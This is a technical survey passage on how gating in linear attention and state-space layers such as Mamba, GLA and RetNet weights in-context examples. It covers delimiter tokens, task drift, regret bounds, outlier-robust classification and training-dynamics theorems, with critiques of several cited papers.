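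Theorem 5 covers only gates that ignore the examples' inputs and labels, because its proof compares the layer only with fixed weights. A gate that responds to the inputs can do slightly better. With one task, $d=1$ and two noiseless examples, the best fixed weights are equal and give a loss of 0.5. If the second example's gate is $\text{sigmoid}(3+x_2)$ and $P$ is tuned to match, the loss is 0.495. Averaged over the sign of $x_2$, this gate is smaller when $|x_2|$ is large, so it partly offsets an unusually large second contribution. The theorem's value is therefore an upper bound on the best loss and not always the exact value.

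### Delimiter tokens

To give different tasks different weights, the gate has to change at the boundary between them. A gate that depends only on the current token can't detect this boundary, because inputs from both tasks have the same distribution and a single pair $(x_i, y_i)$ contains almost no information about which task produced it.

Li and colleagues solve this by inserting a delimiter token after each block and adding $p$ context features to every token:

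$$z_i = (x_i,\ y_i,\ c_i).$$

All examples have the same context vector $\bar c_0$. The delimiter after task $k$ has its own context vector $\bar c_k$, and its input and label are zero. Because its label is zero, a delimiter adds nothing to the state and affects the prediction only through its gate.

The gate is $\phi(w^\top z_i)$, where $w$ is a learned vector and $\phi$ is a function such as the sigmoid. If $\bar c_0, \dots, \bar c_K$ are linearly independent, then for any choice of gate values strictly between 0 and 1, one for each kind of token, some $w$ produces those values regardless of the inputs and labels. For weights in the ratio 1 to 4, the gate should be 1 at every example and 0.25 at the first delimiter. The gate at the second delimiter scales both tasks' weights equally. A sigmoid can't reach exactly 1, so a trained layer can only approach the optimum.

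Without delimiters, the trained gated layer did worse than ungated linear attention in the paper's experiments. Li and colleagues say this is because the gate then depends on random inputs and labels, so the weights vary from prompt to prompt and the layer can't even produce equal weights.

The second part of this explanation depends on the gate formula, $\phi(w^\top z_i)$, having no constant term. If a token holds only an input and a label, the gate can ignore both only if $w=0$, which fixes a sigmoid gate at 0.5. Each new example then halves the weight of all earlier ones. With $d=10$, 50 noiseless examples per task and only the second task relevant, the theory gives this layer a loss of 0.79 per dimension, compared with 0.59 for the ungated layer.

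A learned constant term would remove most of this handicap. A gate fixed at 0.96 for every token would have a loss of 0.24 on the same prompts, compared with 0.18 for perfect weights. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the need for delimiters than it seems, because forgetting at a well-chosen fixed rate gives most of the benefit when the relevant task comes last. The calculation doesn't show what a gate with a constant term would learn in training.

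### Four training experiments

Li and colleagues tested the theory on prompts with two uncorrelated tasks, in ten dimensions and without noise. Each task had the same number of examples, up to 50. For each pair of correlations, they trained linear attention and scalar-gated layers with and without delimiters, using new random context vectors in each run.

At 50 examples per task, the formulas give the following losses per dimension. Always answering zero would give 1.

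| $r$ (older task, newer task) | Ungated | Best scalar gate | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.590 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.590 | 0.443 | 0.443 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.443 |

The trained losses agreed with these predictions across prompt lengths. With delimiters, the scalar-gated layer matched the optimum in the first three settings. In the third it had no advantage over linear attention, since both tasks are equally relevant and equal weights are best. In the fourth it again only matched linear attention, this time because the ordering constraint ruled out the better weights. A layer with a vector gate reached the optimum there. (The paper's discussion calls the scalar-gated loss in the fourth setting lower than the WPGD optimum. By its own equation it must be higher, because the scalar gate minimises over a restricted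 set of weights.)

The fourth setting is the strongest evidence for the theory. In the other three, a successful optimiser would produce the same curves whether or not the ordering constraint existed. In the fourth, the theory predicts a specific failure, which appeared even in the best of ten runs with unrestricted attention weights. But the test covers only two tasks with independent Gaussian inputs.

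### How vector gates escape the ordering

By Theorem 6, a layer with a vector gate can reach the optimal WPGD loss for any order of relevance if the context vectors are linearly independent. Li and colleagues suggest that such a gate may encode different tasks in different subspaces, but their proof uses the variant that copies each label into several rows of the state and makes each row forget at a different delimiter.

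For $r=(0.8,0.2)$, the target weights are proportional to $(4, 1)$. The readout can combine a row that keeps everything with a row that forgets at the first delimiter:

$$4\,(1,1) - 3\,(0,1) = (4,1).$$

With $K$ tasks, $K$ rows are enough. Row $k$ forgets everything before task $k$, and its coefficient in the readout is the change in weight from task $k-1$ to task $k$. The coefficients can have either sign, so the weights can be negative too.

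The vector gate in Theorem 6 acts on the value side of the state, while GLA and RWKV-6 have a separate factor for each key coordinate. The same subtraction is possible on the key side if the key contains two copies of the input, one that persists and one that fades at the delimiter. A query that multiplies the first copy by 4 and the second by −3 then gives the same result, but the key needs twice as many coordinates.

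Several scalar-gated heads can also do it. If two heads store the same pairs but forget at different delimiters, the output projection can subtract one head from the other. The limit in Theorem 5 therefore applies to a single head. Mamba-2 has many heads with separate gates, so the theorem doesn't show that a whole layer must favour recent examples, but it does mean that undoing the preference takes additional heads.

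### Separate gates for writing

A write factor like Mamba-2's also frees the weights from the ordering, although Mamba-2 ties that factor to the gate. *Gated KalmaNet* gives the general form with a separate input gate,

$$S_t = \gamma_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, v_t k_t^\top,$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the usual gate on the old state and $\beta_t$, here a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the write.

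But this freedom helps little in the delimiter prompt. An input gate that depends only on the current token can't write examples from the first task more strongly than examples from the second, because both carry the same context vector. It would help if each example were marked with its task, or if an earlier layer had copied that information from the delimiter.

The input gate does seem to help on real text. *Priming* (2026) reports experiments on hybrid language models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose recurrent layers are Gated KalmaNet layers. Adding $\beta_t$ generally improved performance at context lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, with larger gains at longer lengths. *Priming* attributes this to the gate keeping irrelevant tokens from accumulating in the state. A layer can get this benefit without reversing the ordering, by writing irrelevant tokens weakly when they arrive.

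*Gated KalmaNet* also provides evidence that equal weights are a poor choice for ordinary text. Its ridge regression weights the examples by the usual cumulative gates. In an ablation without input gates, models with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 58.89 on ten language benchmarks with the cumulative gates and 50.45 with equal weights, and the gates improved the score on every benchmark. Weighting therefore helps layers that solve a ridge regression as well as layers that take a single gradient step, although we can't tell from these scores whether the learned weights were close to optimal.

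### How far the delimiters resemble real prompts

Real prompts contain boundaries, such as headings, blank lines, and markers between documents or speakers. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that used explicit delimiters for mixtures of tasks. A model can learn to use such boundaries during training. In the Markov-chain experiment, Mamba learned to set its gate to 0 at a token that marked a change in the probabilities.

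The linearly independent context vectors are less realistic. They give each boundary its own gate, whereas a text usually repeats the same delimiter. If all delimiters are identical and the gate depends only on the current token, every boundary multiplies the past by the same factor $g$. Three tasks then have weights in the ratio $g^2 : g : 1$. This suits $r=(0.2, 0.4, 0.8)$ but not $r=(0.1, 0.7, 0.7)$. The experiments couldn't expose this limit because they used only two tasks, and a single gate value sets the ratio between two weights.

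The gate could also use more than the current token. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) compares gates that depend on the input with gates that also depend on the state. It uses induction-head tasks, in which the model must recall what followed an earlier occurrence of a token. With a state of a single number, state-dependent gates can solve the task for any vocabulary size and sequence length. For gates that depend only on the current token, there is a task with three symbols and five positions that no such model solves perfectly. These theorems don't establish whether training finds the solution, but they suggest one way to do without delimiters, since a state-dependent gate could respond when new labels no longer match what the layer has stored. A deeper model might do something similar with the residuals from earlier layers.

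*Learning to Adapt* (Qin, 2026) replaces the blocks with a task that drifts from step to step. The prompt then has no boundaries to mark, and an example's age indicates its relevance.

The least realistic assumption is that $r$ never changes. A user who puts two tasks in one prompt may ask about either, and the query comes last, after the gates have acted on both. Suppose the query belongs to each task in half of the prompts, and nothing in the earlier tokens indicates which. For fixed weights, the loss depends on $r$ only through its average, which is $(0.5, 0.5)$. With 50 examples per task in ten dimensions, the best fixed weights then give a loss of 0.590, the same as with no gate. Vector gates don't change this loss, since they only widen the choice of fixed weights. If the prompt had indicated the query's task before the examples, the layer could have reached 0.180.

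## When favouring recent examples helps

If an example's age indicates how much it should count, a layer needs neither delimiters nor token-dependent gates. A constant gate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is enough. At the query token, it gives example $i$ of $n$ the weight

$$\omega_i = \lambda^{n+1-i}.$$

RetNet weights tokens this way. With $\lambda=0.9$, the newest example has weight 0.9, the one before it 0.81, and the fiftieth newest 0.005. Most of the weight falls on roughly the last $1/(1-\lambda)$ examples. In a long prompt, an average with these weights is as noisy as a plain average of $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ examples, which is 19 for $\lambda=0.9$.

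Exponential weights can beat equal weights for two unrelated reasons. The task may change during the prompt, so that old examples go out of date. Alternatively, the task may stay the same, but the layer must predict at every step and cannot rescale its sum as examples accumulate.

### A task that drifts

With equal weights, the model estimates the average of all the tasks in the prompt. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) derives the resulting error for ungated linear attention when several tasks follow one another. The error includes the squared distance between the average task so far and the current one. If three successive tasks have slopes 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and this term is (6 − 3)² = 9.

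Qin, Jiang and Zhu study gradual change. Each example has its own task vector, which evolves as

$$w_i = \gamma\, w_{i-1} + e_i, \qquad y_i = w_i^\top x_i,$$

with $0<\gamma\le 1$ and independent Gaussian noise $e_i$. Once the process has settled, tasks $k$ steps apart have correlation $\gamma^k$. For $\gamma=0.95$ the correlation halves about every 14 steps.

To simplify the analysis, Qin and colleagues replace GLA's token-dependent gates with one global $\lambda$. They choose its value before training, and their convergence theorem covers only the projection matrices. For $\gamma<1$ and a suitable small starting point, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches a global minimum of the loss. The trained layer predicts

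$$\hat y = x^\top P \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda^{n+1-i}\, y_i x_i,$$

which is one weighted gradient step with $P$ adapted to both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. If nothing drifts and $\lambda=1$, $P$ becomes the preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues found.

The error formulas give the best value of $\lambda$, though the theorem doesn't show that training would find a good one. Qin and colleagues work out two limiting cases with identity input covariance and large $d$, and the best gate is $\lambda=\gamma$ in both. In the first, the noise $e_i$ is negligible, so every task vector is a shrunken copy of the first. Older examples then have larger labels, and a gate of $\gamma$ cancels the difference. In the second, the prompt is long and the noise dominates. The correlation with the query's task falls by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step back from the query, and the best weights fall at the same rate.

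In a finite dimension, the best gate for a long, settled prompt is smaller than $\gamma$. The error, relative to always answering zero, simplifies to

$$1-\frac{\gamma^2(1-\lambda^2)}{(1-\gamma\lambda)(d+2-d\gamma\lambda)},$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda+\frac1\lambda = \frac{d(1+\gamma^2)+2}{\gamma(d+1)}.$$

For $d=10$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the best $\lambda$ is 0.90. The weights fall faster than the correlations because newer examples already contain much of the information an older one could add.

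The choice of $\lambda$ trades lag against noise. At $\lambda=0.5$ the layer follows the drift closely but averages over the equivalent of only three examples, and its relative error is 0.82. The error falls to 0.66 at $\lambda=0.9$ and rises to 0.70 at $\lambda=0.95$. With equal weights on 100 examples the error is 0.92, so the ungated layer captures almost nothing about the current task.

The best constant gate does at least as well here as any other choice of weights. The products $y_i x_i$ are noisy measurements of a moving vector. The Kalman filter, the standard recursive method for tracking such a vector, also converges to exponential weights, with the $\lambda$ in the equation above as their decay rate. A token-dependent gate could still help if the drift speed varied between prompts, but the layer would have to infer that speed from the examples.

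### How well the drift experiments support the theory

Qin and colleagues trained one-layer models in ten dimensions on prompts of 100 examples, with drift noise of variance 0.01 per coordinate. The best $\lambda$ was below 1, as predicted. Random Gaussian starting weights also worked, although the theorem doesn't cover them. Adding layers lowered the error further. Qin and colleagues attribute this to layers tracking the drift at different timescales.

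They also compared GLA with two classical adaptive filters. Least mean squares (LMS) takes a small gradient step after each example, and recursive least squares (RLS) solves a least-squares problem in which older examples get exponentially less weight. The table lists the reported errors next to two values from the formulas for a settled process.

| $\gamma$ | LMS | RLS | Always answering zero | Best constant gate, in theory |
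|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.264 | 0.256 | 0.278 | 0.245 ($\lambda=0.74$) |
| 0.85 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.360 | 0.304 ($\lambda=0.79$) |
| 0.925 | 0.606 | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.506 ($\lambda=0.87$) |
| 0.95 | 1.007 | 0.888 | 1.026 | 0.674 ($\lambda=0.90$) |
| 0.975 | 1.476 | 1.292 | 2.025 | 1.074 ($\lambda=0.93$) |

GLA had lower errors than both filters, but the comparison is weak because the filters used the same settings for every $\gamma$: a step size of 0.01 for LMS and a forgetting factor of 0.98 for RLS. In several rows, they barely improve on always predicting zero. The best possible predictor for this task is a Kalman filter that uses the inputs and knows $\gamma$ and the noise level.

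In two further experiments on language tasks, the researchers replaced the softmax attention in GPT-2 small with linear attention or GLA, and fine-tuned each version for 1,000 steps on prompts with labelled demonstrations. GLA was more accurate and more confident than linear attention on both sentiment classification and natural language inference. On sentiment, $\lambda=0.9$ gave the best result.

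The paper attributes this gain to the non-stationarity of real data. That explanation is doubtful, because the labels "positive" and "negative" mean the same thing in every demonstration. A gate of 0.9 per token also leaves only 0.5% of a token's weight after 50 more tokens, so each layer mostly uses nearby tokens. The gate may have made linear attention a better replacement for softmax attention in a pretrained model.

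### A fixed task, judged at every step

The H3 experiments suggested that equal weights are no longer best for a fixed task when one layer has to predict at many prompt lengths. Arda and colleagues work out the best weights for a layer that predicts after every example. In their simplest setting, each token contains a complete input-label pair and the next input, so the layer doesn't have to match labels with inputs. They again score a model by its cumulative regret against the Bayes predictor.

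The layer uses the same gate and $P$ at every step. In one-layer linear attention and one-layer state-space models with fixed gates, an example's weight can therefore depend only on its lag, the number of steps since it appeared. The Bayes predictor instead gives each example less weight as the number of examples grows.

The cost is easiest to see in one dimension. Let the inputs have variance 1, let $\tau$ be the variance of $\beta$, and let $v=2\tau+\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single product $xy$ around $\beta$. If an example at lag $u$ has weight $\kappa_u$, the expected squared error of the estimate after $t$ examples is

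$$\tau\,(1-m_t)^2 + v\sum_{u<t}\kappa_u^2, \qquad m_t=\sum_{u<t}\kappa_u.$$

The first term is the cold-start error. When $t$ is small, most lags don't exist yet, so the weights add up to much less than 1 and the estimate is too close to zero. The second term is the noise that remains after averaging. Spreading the weights over more lags reduces the noise but prolongs the cold start.

Summing over $T$ steps gives the following leading terms, where $W=(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$.

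| | Exponential weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^u$ | Equal weights $1/L$ on the last $L$ examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total cold-start error | $\tau W/4$ | $\tau L/3$ |
| Total noise | $vT/W$ | $vT/L$ |
| Best width | $W=2\sqrt{vT/\tau}$ | $L=\sqrt{3vT/\tau}$ |
| Regret at the best width | $\sqrt{\tau v T}$ | $\tfrac{2}{\sqrt3}\sqrt{\tau v T}$ |

Arda and colleagues prove that no other lag-based weights improve on the exponential ones to leading order. In several dimensions, the costs of the separate directions add up. For whitened inputs, let $\tau_i$ be the variance of $\beta$ along direction $i$ and $v_i=\tau_i+\sum_j\tau_j+\sigma^2$. The smallest possible regret is then

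$$\zeta\sqrt T + o(\sqrt T), \qquad \zeta=\sum_i\sqrt{\tau_i v_i}.$$

A state-space model with enough state coordinates achieves this leading term by using a separate constant gate for each direction. With the best window, linear attention has a leading term at least $2/\sqrt3\approx1.15$ times as large. The ratio is higher if the directions differ in variance, because linear attention has to use the same window for all of them.

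Forgetting can help here even though $\beta$ never changes and no example goes out of date. If a linear attention layer keeps the whole context, its best weight per example is about $1.5/T$. After a tenth of the sequence, the weights add up to only 0.15, so the estimate is on average 15% of the true $\beta$. As the sequence grows, the layer's average excess error settles at a quarter of the error from always answering zero. Concentrating the weight on recent lags gives the layer usable estimates early on but makes later estimates noisier.

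In one of the paper's test tasks, the variances are 1 and 4, the noise variance is 1 and $T=4096$. The best gates for the two directions are 0.994 and 0.990, with a leading regret of $8.97\sqrt T$. Attention's best window covers 204 examples, with a leading regret of $10.65\sqrt T$. The same calculation for a single gate shared by both directions gives $9.22\sqrt T$, so most of the advantage over attention in this task comes from the exponential shape of the weights.

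Trained models learned weights close to the predicted ones. Arda and colleagues trained one-layer linear attention from random starting points at four sequence lengths, with seven window sizes for each length. The predicted window had the lowest regret in 13 of the 20 combinations of length and random seed, and the next smaller window had the lowest in the other seven. The weights they recovered differed from the predictions by 13.5% for a trained attention layer and 15.6% for a trained state-space layer.

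The best gate for long sequences depends on which of the two reasons for forgetting applies. In ten dimensions with $\gamma=0.95$, it stays near 0.90 once the sequence is long enough. For a fixed noiseless task with identity covariances, it rises from about 0.970 at $T=100$ to about 0.997 at $T=10{,}000$, and approaches 1 as $T$ grows further.

The advantage of forgetting on a fixed task also depends on the lack of normalisation, because forgetting substitutes for dividing the layer's sum by the number of examples so far. If the layer can do this division, equal weights no longer cause a cold-start problem, and both families reach regret that grows only like $\log T$. With a second layer that corrects for the inputs actually seen, the regret stays bounded.

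### Which weights trained models learn most easily

Full transformers and Mamba-2 include normalisation, so the lag-only limit doesn't apply to them. Arda and colleagues tested whether these models still favour the weights that suit their simplified versions. They trained one-layer models to estimate a hidden number from 128 noisy observations, using 450 training steps and 20 random seeds per condition.

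In the "uniform" task, the number being estimated is fixed, and the best estimate after $t$ observations is their sum divided by $t+1$. In the "exponential" task, the number follows a random walk, and the best estimate is 0.9 times the previous estimate plus 0.1 times the new observation. The second task therefore tests forgetting when the number drifts, not the cold-start argument.

| | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
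|---|---|---|
| Relative prediction error, fixed number | 0.0032 | 0.0061 |
| Relative prediction error, drifting number | 0.0796 | 0.0186 |
| Deviation from the best weights, fixed number | 6% | 49% |
| Deviation from the best weights, drifting number | 68% | 13% |

Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times the transformer's when the number was fixed, but the transformer's regret was 4.3 times Mamba-2's when the number drifted. The first result is compatible with the theorem, which favours exponential weights on a fixed task, because softmax attention with equal scores automatically divides by the number of tokens. The transformer can therefore use equal weights without a cold-start penalty.

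Neither result reflects a hard limit of the architecture. When the researchers started each model partway towards the weights it had failed to learn, then trained it as before, Mamba-2's error on the fixed number fell by 60%, to below the ordinary transformer's. The transformer's error on the drifting number fell by 70%, to about 1.3 times the ordinary Mamba-2's. In a smaller test with two seeds and 1,800 steps, the transformer learned exponential weights without this help, though it kept its advantage on the fixed number. The experiment therefore measures which weights a one-layer model learns quickly on scalar data.

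### Predicting the next state of a dynamical system

A prompt can also be a series of values recorded from a moving system, with no separate labels, and the model has to predict the next value. The state of a recurrent layer can then summarise the recent motion. *HiPPO-Prophecy* (Arangath Joseph, Haefeli and colleagues, 2024) constructs weights that do this without training. It starts from HiPPO, a method for choosing the matrices $A$ and $B$ so that the state holds the coefficients of the past signal in a fixed set of basis functions.

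They contribute a readout that turns these coefficients into the signal's current slope. The layer then extrapolates one step ahead from the current value and the slope. If the signal's $k$-th derivative is at most $L$ in magnitude, with $k\ge3$, the bound on the Fourier version's slope error scales as $L/N^{k-2}$, where $N$ is the size of the state. With $k=4$, doubling the state cuts this bound by a factor of four.

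In experiments on several kinds of signal, longer contexts reduced the error, and training didn't improve on the constructed weights. Starting the readout from random values gave worse results. The layer learns in context only in a limited sense, because it applies the same linear extrapolation to every signal and doesn't infer the system's equations. The construction uses fixed gates, and Arangath Joseph and colleagues leave open the effect of token-dependent gates.

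Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, make the much stronger claim that a selective state-space model trained on many linear Gaussian systems approaches the Bayes-optimal predictor and beats predictors based on gradient descent when the noise is correlated over time. Their first theorem assumes a sufficiently expressive network and a global optimum of training, which already gives most of the conclusion. In the proof, they then assert, without deriving it, that the state uses the data as efficiently as possible.

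The paper's link to the Kalman filter also contains an error. For a system with transition matrix $A$, observation matrix $C$ and gain $K_t$, the filter multiplies its old estimate by $A-K_tCA$, but the paper uses $A-K_tC$. With $A=0.9$, $C=1$ and $K_t=0.5$, the correct factor is 0.45 and the paper's is 0.4. The filter's gain also changes from step to step, while the gates in the paper's model depend only on the current observation and so can't vary with the step number. The second theorem compares the model with a predictor that only averages past observations, although trained linear attention can do more.

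The experiments are more useful than the theorems. On small synthetic systems, a selective layer with about 4,200 parameters came close to the Bayes-optimal error, while a linear transformer of similar size levelled off at a higher error. But the transformer had no positional encoding, which is a serious disadvantage when the newest observations matter most.

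## What training arrives at

Gradient descent may fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. In Tian and colleagues' regression experiments, plain Mamba models did little better than always predicting zero, even though their short convolution can pair inputs with labels. Theorists prove three kinds of results about such layers, and only one concerns what training finds.

A representability proof shows that some setting of the parameters computes the desired function, usually by writing it down. Arda and colleagues do this for the state-space layer with $\sqrt T$ regret, choosing the filter, the products and the gates by hand. Their proof doesn't show that training would lead to the same setting. An impossibility proof does constrain training, because if no setting computes the function, gradient descent can't find one.

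The theorems in *Gating is Weighting* are loss-landscape results. They identify the parameters with the lowest loss but do not show whether training reaches them.

A training-dynamics result proves where the parameters end up when training begins from a stated starting point. For linear attention, *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) distinguishes Ahn and colleagues' description of the best parameters from Zhang and colleagues' proof of convergence. *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi, 2026) gives one result that falls between these two kinds. It characterises the solution that gradient descent approaches in linear state-space classifiers, but assumes that the model fits the training data and that the direction of its weights converges.

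Proofs about training dynamics usually need the strongest assumptions. For gated layers, the most important one is whether the gate itself is trained.

### Linear regression with a fixed gate

In *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) study one Mamba layer on the standard test, with $n$ noiseless pairs and identity input covariance. Every prompt has a new $\beta$, so the layer can't lower its loss by memorising labels, a shortcut that Tong and colleagues study.

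The write matrix $W_B$ and the read matrix $W_C$ start with independent standard Gaussian entries. Gradient descent then trains them on the expected loss over all prompts. The gate stays fixed at

$$\alpha = e^{-(\ln 2)/n}.$$

If the state is large enough and the learning rate small enough, the layer converges with high probability to the prediction

$$\hat y = x^\top \sum_{i=1}^n c\,(1-\alpha)\,\alpha^{n+1-i}\, y_i x_i, \qquad c = \frac{2(1+\alpha)}{\alpha\,(3(1-\alpha)d+4-2\alpha)}.$$

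This is a weighted gradient step from zero with exponential weights. The layer could also use a weighted sum of $y_i^2$, since $W_B$ acts on the whole token, but training drives that term to zero. *Gating is Weighting* sets the corresponding entries to zero by construction, a choice that this training result justifies.

The proof has to show that training doesn't get stuck. For one input coordinate, let $u$ be the column of $W_B$ that writes it, $r$ the column of $W_C$ that reads it, and $m = r^\top u$. If $m$ is zero for some coordinates and $c$ for the others, the gradient can vanish even though the layer ignores part of the input. Leaving out small cross terms, one training step gives

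$$m_{\text{new}} - c \approx \big(1-\eta\, a\,(\|u\|^2+\|r\|^2)\big)\,(m-c),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $a$ a positive constant. With $d_h$ state coordinates, random columns have squared lengths near $d_h$, while the inner products between different columns are only of order $\sqrt{d_h}$. The distance to $c$ therefore shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step, and the cross terms stay too small to stop it. To guarantee this, the theorem needs $d_h$ to grow at least like $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. In practice much less seems to be enough. With $d=4$ and $n=30$, the theoretical loss is 0.295, and trained layers averaged 0.293 with 8 state coordinates and 0.296 with 20.

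### How much the fixed gate forgets

The gate halves a contribution over $n$ steps. The oldest example has

$$\alpha^{n-1} = 2^{-(n-1)/n}$$

times the weight of the newest, which is 0.507 for $n=50$. With $d=4$, the weights rise from 0.0126 for the oldest example to 0.0249 for the newest, while the best ungated layer gives every example 0.0182.

Such mild forgetting costs little. The expected squared error, relative to always answering zero, is

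$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = 3(d+1)\,\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha} \approx 1.04\,\frac{d+1}{n}.$$

The same formula holds for the best ungated layer, with $\rho=(d+1)/n$. The gate therefore has about the same effect as removing 4% of the examples. Jiang and colleagues report this small disadvantage. In ten dimensions with 10 examples, their layer's loss is 2.667, compared with 2.619 for optimal linear attention. With 70 examples, the losses are 0.702 and 0.679.

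Their theorem states the simpler bound $3d(d+1)/(2n)$, for a loss defined as half the squared error. The bound correctly shows the loss falling in proportion to $1/n$, but in long prompts it is about three times the actual loss. With $d=4$ and $n=50$, the bound is 0.6 and the loss is 0.188. For $n\le 3(d+1)$, the bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss than the $d/2$ from always answering zero.

### Is the trained layer doing online gradient descent?

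Jiang and colleagues read the result as a form of online gradient descent, which updates an estimate after each example. Let $\tilde h_i$ be the state after example $i$, projected through the trained read matrix. Then

$$\tilde h_i = \tilde h_{i-1} + (1-\alpha)\,(c\,y_i x_i - \tilde h_{i-1}).$$

This has the form of an online update with step size $1-\alpha$. It is a gradient step on $\tfrac12\|\tilde h - c\,y_i x_i\|^2$, the squared distance between the state and a rescaled product of label and input. But online least squares, the LMS filter from the drift experiments, takes its step on the squared prediction error:

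$$\hat\beta_i = \hat\beta_{i-1} + \eta\,(y_i - x_i^\top\hat\beta_{i-1})\,x_i.$$

The bracket contains the current prediction error. The Mamba update has no such term, so Jiang and colleagues call $c\,y_i x_i$ a pseudo-gradient.

Online least squares and a trained Mamba layer behave differently when the estimate is already correct. Suppose the true $\beta$ is $(2,-1)$, the state equals it, and the next pair is $(1,0)\to 2$. The prediction error is zero, so online least squares does not change the estimate. In a Mamba layer trained with $d=2$ and $n=10$, where $\alpha$ is 0.933 and $c$ is 1.634, the state moves to about $(2.08, -0.93)$. Repeating the pair would move the first coordinate towards 3.27.

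The gap grows very large over many examples. With noiseless Gaussian data and a step size of $1/(d+2)$, online least squares multiplies its expected squared error by $(d+1)/(d+2)$ at each example. For $d=4$, with the two trained layers tuned to each prompt length, the errors relative to always predicting zero are as follows.

| Examples | Trained Mamba layer | Best ungated layer | Online least squares |
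|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.342 | 0.333 | 0.162 |
| 50 | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.0001 |

All three agree after one example, because the prediction error of a zero estimate equals the label. After that, the Mamba layer behaves almost exactly like the single gradient step of linear attention. The "online" interpretation correctly describes the order in which the layer processes the examples, but not how it learns from them.

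Jiang and colleagues also argue that selection is essential, because a plain S4 layer multiplies its inputs by the same coefficients whatever the task. This is true of an S4 layer by itself, which can't form the products $y_i x_i$. But in their theorem, only the write and the read depend on the token, and the gate is constant, as in RetNet.

### The exponential weights are an assumption

Jiang and colleagues fix the exponential weights before training. They set the gate's dependence on the token to zero and choose its constant term to give $\Delta = (\ln 2)/n$, which matches the gate to the prompt length. Equal weights are best for this task, so training might move the gate towards 1 if it could also change the constant term.

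The paper uses a symmetry argument to justify the other half of the assumption. Inputs and labels are as likely to be positive as negative, so when the gate doesn't depend on the token, the gradient with respect to that dependence is zero. This makes a constant gate a stationary point, but doesn't show that training moves towards it. In training from a random start, the gate vector's length fell from 0.888 to 0.180 after 70 epochs and 0.177 after 80. The gate's dependence on the token became much weaker but seemed to level off above zero.

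*Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) studies labels that are a nonlinear function of the input's component along a single direction. It proves that a Mamba layer with an MLP, trained by gradient methods, needs a number of examples comparable to what a softmax transformer needs. But like the previous result, the proof keeps the gating weights fixed, and it assumes that forgetting is negligible.

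### Training the gate on corrupted examples

In *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Gating is Weighting*) train the gate. The task is binary classification, with prompts in which some examples have misleading labels.

Each input is a sum of patterns, which are fixed, mutually orthogonal vectors. It contains one relevant pattern, which determines the label, and one irrelevant pattern with a random coefficient. Each task has two relevant patterns, one for the label $+1$ and one for $-1$. A fraction $p_{\text{train}}$ of the training examples also contain an outlier pattern and have random labels. The query never contains an outlier pattern. The paper gives the example of a set of film reviews in which every review that mentions "James Bond" is labelled positive, whatever it says about the film.

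The model is the one-layer Mamba with $A=-1$ from the unrolling. Each token $z_i$ has write strength $s_i = \sigma(w^\top z_i)$ and gate $1-s_i$. Stochastic gradient descent trains $w$, $W_B$ and $W_C$. $W_B$ and $W_C$ start as small multiples of the identity on the input coordinates, so even before training, the layer matches inputs that share a pattern.

After training, the attention scores concentrate on examples that share the query's relevant pattern. The gate gives every outlier a very small weight and, among clean examples, gives more weight to those close to the query.

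We can see why from the gradient for $w$. Whenever $s_j$ is large, token $j$ erases part of what the state holds from earlier useful examples. A clean token makes up for this by writing a useful label, but an outlier's random label contributes nothing on average. Training therefore lowers $w^\top z_j$ much further for outliers than for clean examples. An outlier with $s_j$ near zero writes almost nothing and leaves the state intact.

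The preference for nearby examples is strong. Li and colleagues prove that the weight of the $j$-th closest clean example is at least a constant times $1/2^{j-1}$. If $s_i$ is one half at every clean example, each new one halves the weights of all the earlier ones. In Jiang and colleagues' layer, a weight takes the whole prompt to halve. Li and colleagues' clean examples have exact labels, so a few are enough to classify the query, but such fast forgetting would make regression less accurate.

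Part of this preference probably comes from the gate formula, which, like the formula in the delimiter experiments, has no constant term. Released Mamba models have one, and their small initial step sizes keep most gates much closer to 1.

### How many outliers the layer tolerates

Let $l_{\text{train}}$ and $l_{\text{test}}$ be the numbers of examples in training and test prompts. The trained Mamba layer has a guarantee for test prompts whose fraction of outliers is below

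$$\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{p_{\text{train}}\, l_{\text{train}}}{l_{\text{test}}}\Big).$$

For linear attention trained on the same kind of prompts, the guarantee requires a fraction below 1/2.

The Mamba condition limits the number of outliers in a test prompt to the average number in a training prompt. With 20 examples in each prompt and $p_{\text{train}}=0.6$, the limit is 12 outliers, or 60%. The tolerated fraction approaches 1 only if test prompts are short enough relative to training prompts. Test prompts also can't be too short, because the number of clean examples has to grow at least like $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of relevant patterns.

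When every outlier has the wrong label, the limit of 1/2 follows from majority voting. If ten examples share the query's pattern and six of them are outliers, the ungated layer adds up six votes for the wrong answer and four for the right one. With other kinds of corruption, the layer may still work above 1/2, since both theorems give only sufficient conditions. Below 1/2, the number of examples required by the linear-attention guarantee grows like $f/(0.5-f)^2$, where $f$ is the outlier fraction. This factor is 40 at $f=0.4$ and 180 at $f=0.45$, while Mamba's factor, $1/(1-f)$, stays below 2.

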